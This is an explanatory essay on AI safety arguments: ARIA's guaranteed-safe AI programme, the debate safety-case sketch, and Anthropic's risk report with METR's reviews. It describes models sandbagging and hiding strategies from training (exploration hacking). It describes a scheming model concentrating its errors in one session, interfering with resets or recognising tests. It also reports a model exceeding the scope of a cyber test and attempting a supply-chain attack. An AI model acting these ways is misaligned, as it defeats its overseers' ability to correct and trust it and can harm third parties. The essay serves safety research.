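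One day: (1 − 0.000001)^1,440 ≈ 99.9%

One year: (1 − 0.000001)^525,600 ≈ 59%

They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and having a simple backup ready. In the tank, a flow meter reading above 6 litres a minute could trigger a valve that closes the outlet. Switching off the main controller is not always enough, since a moving car still needs something to steer it.

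### "Cause no serious harm to people"

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), writes out a specification for harm. In words, it is

P(somebody is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

To check it, one runs the world model twice with the same chance events, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing, and looks for anyone harmed only in the first run.

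The specification fails first because "harmed" is the only term without an exact meaning. Until someone defines harm, nobody can say what the world model must include or what the verifier must prove. Dalrymple and colleagues point to theoretical definitions of harm, but accept that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

Even with an agreed definition, this formula would give strange results. Suppose an AI system vaccinates ten million people, and the vaccine has a one-in-a-million risk of a serious reaction. The vaccine will almost certainly harm somebody, so the system would fail, however many lives it saves. A system that runs a ventilator and carelessly lets the patient die would pass, because the patient would also have died if it had done nothing.

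The designer could replace harm with something measurable, such as hospital admissions. But a capable system might keep admissions down by making hospitals harder to reach. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The designer could instead train a network to recognise harm, but that would bring back the problem of the guarded diamond, because the proof would show only that the network never reports harm. Or the specification could forbid whatever the system *believes* to be harmful, but checking that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short summary of the agenda, says that the agenda doesn't require eliciting latent knowledge but does require a solution to ontology identification. The first claim is true only if the specification never mentions what the system believes.

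The world model would be the next part to fail, because it has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing each person a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting exactly what they will do. The proof must then hold for everything in the range. A wider range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it can make safety impossible to prove. If users of the tank could draw anything up to 50 litres a minute, no controller could keep the level above 20. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about household chemicals could do so many things with the answer that a realistic range may rule out a proof.

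### Objections to proofs about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. They ruled out software failures caused by certain faults in the code, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave roughly 80% of the risk.

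Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that any argument for safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. The figure of one in a million for the tank would have to come from records of how much water people draw, which is the kind of evidence the proof was supposed to improve on. Dickson would call the result an estimate and reserve "guarantee" for something stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word for both proofs and limits on probability, as long as they hold relative to a stated model.

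Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting what a new virus will do to people might require simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The data needed for such a model would also be missing. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took a team at Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

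A commenter replied that this misrepresents the proposal, which includes narrower aims such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser that refuses a fixed list of sequences needs no model of the body, but a list of known pathogens doesn't protect against new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection does apply to that system.

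Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out a complicated plan to take control, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. However, the AI system might be the only one that has this model, in a form nobody can audit. Guaranteeing safety is also harder than carrying out an attack, because a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works.

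They respond to the specification problem by saying that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. The comparison is fair, but in making it they concede that the problem remains. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) favors using formal verification alongside other approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

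### ARIA tries to build the parts

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. He planned a workflow called a gatekeeper. AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Other models would search for proofs, and a training process would produce a controller that was easy to verify. Only a controller whose proof passed a simple, trusted checker would go into use. He divided the work into three areas, each meant to refute a sceptical claim:

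| Area | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool that lets experts on, say, power grids or epidemics write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | A system that provably meets a specification can't compete | A trained controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in production |

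Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees of this kind.

The plan then changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, which would have given £18 million to one organisation, and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the new focus. According to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use models might not become openly available. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. Ammann's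 new thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before.

By dropping the second round, ARIA put off the work that would have tested Dickson's objections most directly. But it did not make these changes in response to a failed proof or experts' inability to model a power grid.

In cybersecurity, the world model is smaller. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a program, so the program's possible responses can in principle be described completely. To keep the model this simple, ARIA leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit a badly configured system or measure a chip's physical emissions. It cites an estimate that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

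ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one independent team to attack it. Each eight-week cycle includes a week of attacks to test the assumptions that a proof relies on, because the specification may be incomplete and the list of threats may leave out a real one.

In early December 2026, the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still listed the first teams as yet to be announced, and the call remained open. The programme has a budget of £59 million and ends in late 2027. Its theory teams are supposed to define common languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of their projects as closed and others as active. An applications team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing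 products with industrial partners. ARIA has yet to announce a controller in everyday use with a quantitative guarantee.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proving properties of software used to be extremely slow. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. The result was useful, since seL4 was among the verified components that withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter, in an American military programme.

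AI systems now do much of this work. ARIA reports that a 2025 benchmark gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, and on 27% in Lean. AI has improved a lot since then, as its solutions to famous mathematical problems in autumn 2026 show. People have to trust only the proof checker, not the AI that finds the proof. Of the three parts, the verifier is now by far the closest to being available.

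In that benchmark, however, people had already supplied the specifications. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who wants to outlaw artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, gives a similar example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, using addition, where everyone agrees on what a correct result is. His group took a network that had learned to add, automatically extracted its method as a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds *all* numbers correctly.

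Proofs that take little work to produce help somewhat with the world model, because a verifier can then handle a larger model, or one that allows for more possibilities. It might even be possible to prove that a simple model follows from the laws of physics, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as a very ambitious option. But they point out that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, somebody had to measure the tank's limit of 6 litres a minute, because no proof could have supplied it.

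AI systems can help with the specification by searching for cases in which two definitions of harm disagree, or in which one gives an absurd result, as with the vaccine and the ventilator. They could produce thousands of these, but people would still have to decide which results were right. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding tools to help people audit them. AI systems will also help write the specifications. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it will accept a valid proof about a specification that leaves out some kind of harm. How much AI can help with this work therefore depends partly on how well aligned it is, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.

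## A safety argument for a model trained by debate

A developer that can't prove a system safe can still make a safety case, arguing from evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The main parts of a safety case are claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, a manufacturer might claim that a lift won't fall if its cable snaps. The evidence might be a test in which engineers cut the cable of an identical lift and the brakes held. The argument is that this lift's brakes would also hold, because the brakes and the load are the same.

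Most claims are too broad for a single test, so the people who write a safety case divide them into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. They then have to argue that the smaller claims leave out nothing important. They also have to address defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the argument if true, such as rust on the brakes.

People write a safety case sketch before the evidence exists. They suppose that a developer has a safe system, write out the argument the developer would make, and note what the developer would have to know. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) for a model trained by having two AI models argue in front of a judge. They don't think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

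### Dividing alignment among specialists

The sketch comes from the alignment team of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. In May 2025, AISI explained that the team was organising its research this way because the most useful alignment problem to work on often depends on what other people are doing, and those connections are hard to see. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to experiment on, and neglect others that matter more.

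A sketch of the safety argument shows how its parts connect. The team expected many of the gaps in the argument to be well-defined questions in existing fields, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. Specialists could then answer them without mastering all of alignment, and the team planned to find and fund such people. It thought the problems already on its list could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

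The team started with honesty because many of the ways an AI system could do great harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. The team also considered honesty easier to define than other parts of alignment. In the sketch, honesty means giving correct answers. A model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief would not count as honest, although it would satisfy ARC's wish for a model that tells people what it knows.

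### How debate training works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model looks for mistakes and objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation, and the second disputes a step that relies on a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check in a minute. The judge's verdict determines both models' rewards, and training makes each better at winning.

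The hope is that lying is a losing strategy because the opponent can always steer the debate toward the lie. This works in an idealised setting where both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A judge who can only do quick calculations can then reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read very few bits of such a debate, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

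### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a model slightly better than people at AI research. The model works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the model has 12 hours to run experiments and write a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human work. They then reset the datacentre. A separate copy, which can't run code, answers developers' questions directly. That copy could mislead or manipulate staff, so it needs its own safety argument.

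The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. The model's error rate stays low while it is in use.
4. In this setting, a model with a low error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

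### Learning to play well

Training should end in an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could increase its reward by changing its strategy. The developer needs a proof that models of a realistic size can play equilibrium strategies, and records showing that further training brings little improvement. The hardest part is showing that training hasn't stopped too early, at a point where small changes to a debater's strategy don't help but a very different strategy would.

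The sketch focuses on one way this could happen, called exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training the other further. If the frozen debater keeps scoring about as well as before, that is evidence it wasn't holding back. But the result would be the same if the second debater was also avoiding the strategy that would have beaten the frozen one.

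They list several other ideas and admit that they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee. Even the assumption that exploration hacking is the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and the sketch leaves the space for evidence blank. But the problem is now narrower, because the developer no longer has to define scheming or detect it in general, and only has to show that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Someone replying for the team under the published agenda said that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of the problem than before, which was encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable.

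### Whether good play means correct answers

Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer, so nobody can check the model's answers directly against the truth. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a process they call M, which is far too slow to run. In M, every line of argument and counterargument is followed to its end, where a judge evaluates it. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, and this happens six times, M needs a million judgements, while a debate follows one path and needs only one. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are true.

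M could be wrong even though it considers everything. An experienced researcher may know that an experiment won't work without being able to say why, and no chain of argument would then establish that the experiment will fail. A judge might also accept a false claim if a word changes meaning during the argument. For example, "the method works" could mean that it works on familiar tasks in one branch and on new tasks in another, and a judge who sees only the endpoints wouldn't notice.

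The judges could be wrong too. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many debates, but shared biases don't. A model trained to imitate people would also do most of the judging, and it might misrepresent them on purpose. Developers could test judges on debates in subjects such as mathematics, where the developers know the right answers, but judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. In earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text under discussion. As of the 2025 sketch, experiments had not shown this benefit when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

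### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also give a different answer from M. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving described how researchers discovered this. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules before finding one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could locate. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake, the dishonest one could ask where it was.

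Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this *obfuscated arguments problem* with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false.

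The opponent can easily find out that the number isn't prime. One simple test is to divide 2^(p−1) by p, which leaves a remainder of 1 if p is an odd prime. Dividing 2^14 = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal that its factors are 3 and 5. There is no publicly known way to find the factors of a number with hundreds of digits in a reasonable time.

The opponent therefore has to guess which range to challenge. If the opponent guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that has no factors, and the dishonest debater wins. If the opponent guesses right, the dishonest debater can divide that range into ten again. If the ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, the opponent has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right six times. M would catch the lie because it checks every range. The judge can't side with a debater just for insisting that there's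 a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say this about any long, correct argument.

### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate removes the opponent's need to find the mistake. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the probability is. In the last round the probability is compared with a human judge's answer, and in earlier rounds with the estimator's next set of probabilities.

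In the prime number example, the estimator says that the number is almost certainly not prime and gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't tell which range is the exception. If it picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the range has no factor and loses 0.9 when it has one:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, because if the prover could tell which range contained the factor, an estimator with somewhat more computing power could too.

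Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under the protocol, an honest prover that knows the answers and has a suitable argument earns at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator with limited extra computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to a limit proportional to how often its answers are right. A developer could then tell from the prover's reward whether training had worked.

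A suitable argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 published studies support it.

| Studies in favour | Studies that must be wrong to reverse the result | ρ |
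|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |

A proof that needs every step is as unstable as an argument of its length can be. Suppose an honest prover gives a correct ten-step proof. The estimator can reply that exactly one step is wrong, without knowing which, and give each step a 90% probability of being correct. These are the same probabilities as in the prime example, and each is off by only 0.1, so the prover gains little by challenging them. The protocol can't distinguish this proof from an obfuscated argument, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

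Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, though the guarantee has other limits. The estimator's extra computing grows eightfold with each additional smaller claim, so ten claims multiply it by more than a billion. The proof constructs the estimator with a calculation that requires the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. Under one theorem, the prover at equilibrium is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions if it knows the answer on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them and the argument is stable on all but the same fraction, where d is the number of rounds. For accuracy above 95% with ρ = 4 and five rounds, each condition can fail on at most one question in about 410,000.

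The main theorem published in June 2025 was also wrong, because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version from July 2026 includes them as coauthors.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

These three and Jonah Brown-Cohen soon replaced the protocol. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater divides its claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The second debater then either objects that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, in which case the first debater loses at once, or picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

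If the first debater says that 66 of the 99 studies support its conclusion, and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false too. A random pick finds one of them about a quarter of the time. With five rounds like this and ρ = 4, a debate exposes a lie with a probability of at least

(1/4)^5 = 1/1,024

About 3,000 debates would therefore catch it with a probability of 95%. Checking every endpoint would take 99^5 judgements, or about 9.5 billion.

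The new protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The second debater needs to understand only how the argument fits together, not which parts are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. In the example, if every endpoint poses a different question, any checker that is right 95% of the time has to ask more than 900 questions, even with an honest debater's help. Getting past the stability condition would therefore mean changing the setting, not just the protocol, for instance by using knowledge of how people reach their judgements. Classical proof systems gain a lot of power from a similar step, but Li and colleagues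 think the methods used there are unlikely to carry over, because applying them here would be like reading the code of human judgement.

Nobody has shown how many questions in AI research have stable arguments. In the June 2026 interview, before the correction and the new protocol, Irving said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The later results specify when debate avoids them but don't show that the questions people care about meet that condition.

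### Keeping the error rate low in use

A model might behave well in training and then change once people start to rely on it. To guard against this, the developer in the sketch never stops training the model. Debates cover every answer and every action in the datacentre, and the developer retrains the model on the results at short intervals. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

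To support this claim, the developer would need to show that it has set up the retraining correctly and does it often enough. This is the easiest of the four claims to support, but only where the developer can safely wait to correct mistakes until after they happen. Retraining would come too late if a single action could cause a disaster.

### When a low error rate is enough

A theorem about debate would give what UK AISI calls an *asymptotic guarantee*, a proof that a training process will meet some specification given enough resources, such as training time, good human data and a large enough network. The team chose this as a compromise between experiments on today's models, which may not be strong enough evidence about later ones, and a full formal proof of safety, which may be too hard. Even with unlimited resources, the guarantee is usually only that the model is right with probability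 1 − ε, where ε is small but not zero.

Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions in each 12-hour session, 0.1% of them are bad (an average of ten per session), and sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions. If the errors fall at random, fewer than one session in a million will have 30 or more. But over 1,000 sessions, the same error rate allows 10,000 bad actions, and a model that could choose where to put them could behave perfectly in 999 sessions and make every action in the remaining one bad. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but a capable model might save them for the cases that matter most.

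Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much damage as possible. They rely on retraining to limit how many errors the model can make in a session, and on resetting the datacentre to stop errors from adding up across sessions. The evidence would be a study of how many bad actions each kind of harm requires, and a calculation showing that the model can't take that many in one session. The limit on errors has to hold in every session, not just on average. Retraining helps only with errors that debate can catch, and a scheming model would choose errors that debate can't catch. They also list other ways the argument could fail: the model might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

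Correct answers can also do harm. A paper could contain only true statements and still mislead its readers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules may reveal information they shouldn't.

### Judges who share a mistake

The team's list of problems includes designing a debate that still works when human judges make systematic errors. A commenter on the agenda doubted anyone could usefully define "systematic", asking "if you make your model detailed enough, what error isn't systematic?" A full account of how people go wrong would have to include what they really want and what they would think if they understood more, which is most of the alignment problem. The commenter thought notions like this are too big to define first and apply afterwards, and that researchers should instead study how an AI system could safely learn them. They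 didn't expect debate to succeed, but thought many of the smaller problems in the agenda would be useful anyway.

The team's reply assumes only that judges are wrong about some fraction ε of the questions they might face, without saying which or why, so it doesn't have to define systematic error. The protocol should then check whether errors on some set of questions of that size could reverse the conclusion and, if so, report uncertainty. For example, if 66 of 99 studies favour the conclusion, it is safe when judges may be wrong about ten of the studies, but the protocol should report uncertainty when they may be wrong about 20.

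This turns a vague notion into a numerical requirement that a protocol can meet or fail. But somebody still has to justify the number. If judges share a bias about a whole subject, they could be wrong about most of the questions in it, and finding that out would require much of the knowledge the commenter had in mind. The team acknowledged that its approach still needs a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than before.

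### Funding work on the gaps

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund meant to bring specialists to problems like these. It posed several questions about debate, including whether the estimator could work with less computing power and whether prover-estimator debate could again include the counterarguments and cross-examination it had dropped.

The fund received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants in February 2026, from a total of £27 million. The three projects described in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* address related problems, but none is mainly about debate protocols:

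- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, which bears on whether training ends where the theory says it should.

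Li and colleagues, who produced the strongest result on debate so far, acknowledge grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and the US National Science Foundation, but not from the Alignment Project. A second round of Alignment Project funding was due in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Irving, Jacob Pfau and others have left AISI to found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory. It has a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Resolution aims to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It warns that debate is useless if the safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them, a gap the sketch left open in 2025. *Towards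 a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also argues that the theory should make learning central. A model that seems to solve very hard problems has probably learned something about the particular cases that arise in the world, and the usual theory of debate leaves this out.

Experiments are still far from the long debates the theory describes. In June 2026, Irving said models could manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy fell. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the two models, but the success rate fell in every game as the stronger model improved.

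Some developers already use parts of the idea. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model for mathematics whose training used one model to criticise proofs and another to criticise those criticisms. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production.

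## Safety arguments for models already in use

The debate sketch leaves blanks for the evidence, but a company that wants to release a model this month has to argue from what it can already measure. The easiest argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question, even if it tried. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which UK AISI wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2024, describes an argument of this kind about cyberattacks.

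### From a claim about cyber risk to a test result

The template starts with the claim that the developer wants to make and works down to something the developer can test:

1. Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. To support this, the developer divides the risk into *risk models*, each with an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In one, the AI helps somebody without technical expertise to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
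3. The developer then needs to examine only the easiest risk models, since a model that can't manage those very probably can't manage harder ones.
4. Capture-the-flag tasks stand in for each remaining risk model. In these exercises, the AI has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Expert opinion or trials with people justify the choice of tasks.
5. The developer tests the model on the tasks, or measures whether people do better with its help. It must also show that it tried hard to get the model's best performance, and that the model wasn't *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose.

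If the model fails the tasks, the developer can read the list from bottom to top as a safety argument, but any of the steps may be weak. For example, if a model fails a task in all 40 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker can try far more than 40 times.

UK AISI points out that developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests as a sign of safety. Writing it out makes the disputed step easier to find, but doesn't guarantee that every step is there. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the full template offers only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

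The institute considered the template good enough for weak models. It warned that confidence should fall as test results approach the level at which a model would be dangerous, which the template doesn't specify. Near that level, it matters much more whether the tasks resemble real attacks and whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A developer would then have to argue from safeguards as well. The developer would still need to claim that the model can't do harm intentionally, because safeguards against misuse by people wouldn't prevent that.

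### Models that outgrow the tests

That warning soon applied to real models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't use the results to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks first.

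METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it had chosen poor measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had shared a little further evidence. This judgement is reasonable, but it is far from the template, in which a failed test directly supports the claim. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

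In July 2026, a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 itself caused harm. UK AISI had given the model a capture-the-flag task with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on. After this incident, it is hard to argue that the model is safe because it is unable to attack anyone.

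### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic had begun to write longer arguments the year before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations Anthropic might one day have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks.

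Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models that the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall. The report runs to 186 pages, and as the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, it raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The argument for that rating has eight claims:

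| | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects the models' behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
| 4 | Unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is expected to do little harm |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 |
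| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 |
| 7 | The list of threats is good enough |
| 8 | The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low |

Claim 1 is an inability argument. Claims 5 and 6 depend on measures such as automated review of the models' actions inside the company, restricted computing environments, and human review of code changes.

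Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. Its earlier models had not turned out to be misaligned in this way. Experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble suggested that such misalignment was somewhat unlikely, as did an examination of how the company had trained these particular models. Its alignment assessment, which studies the models' behaviour, also indicated that it was unlikely. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to conclude "very unlikely". That is legitimate if the reasons are independent. If a model could hide its aims from the assessment, though, its predecessors might have done so too, and then the first and last reasons would both fail.

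Anthropic acknowledges that the argument could be wrong in several ways. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. Abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than expected.

### Why METR agreed and still objected

In October, METR staff assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic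 left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An invented calculation shows why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, a 10% chance that such a model would be capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it:

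0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25%

Now suppose that a stronger model raises the second figure to 80%, while its alignment and the safeguards stay the same:

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 2%

The risk is eight times as high. An argument that depends on the second figure has to be made again for each new model and gets weaker as models improve. Good evidence about the first or third figure would put a developer in a better position, but Jurkovic and colleagues found this evidence lacking.

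METR's review has limits too. METR calls it relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change after Anthropic's feedback.

METR had better access for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had been harsher about the corresponding section of the company's February report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported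 its rating of the risk as very low. The part of the safety argument that rests on limited capabilities, which reassured METR in October, is therefore likely to be the first to stop holding.

### When a model suspects a test

To replace an inability argument, a developer needs evidence that the model behaves well when it could do harm. Most of this evidence comes from tests, but a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

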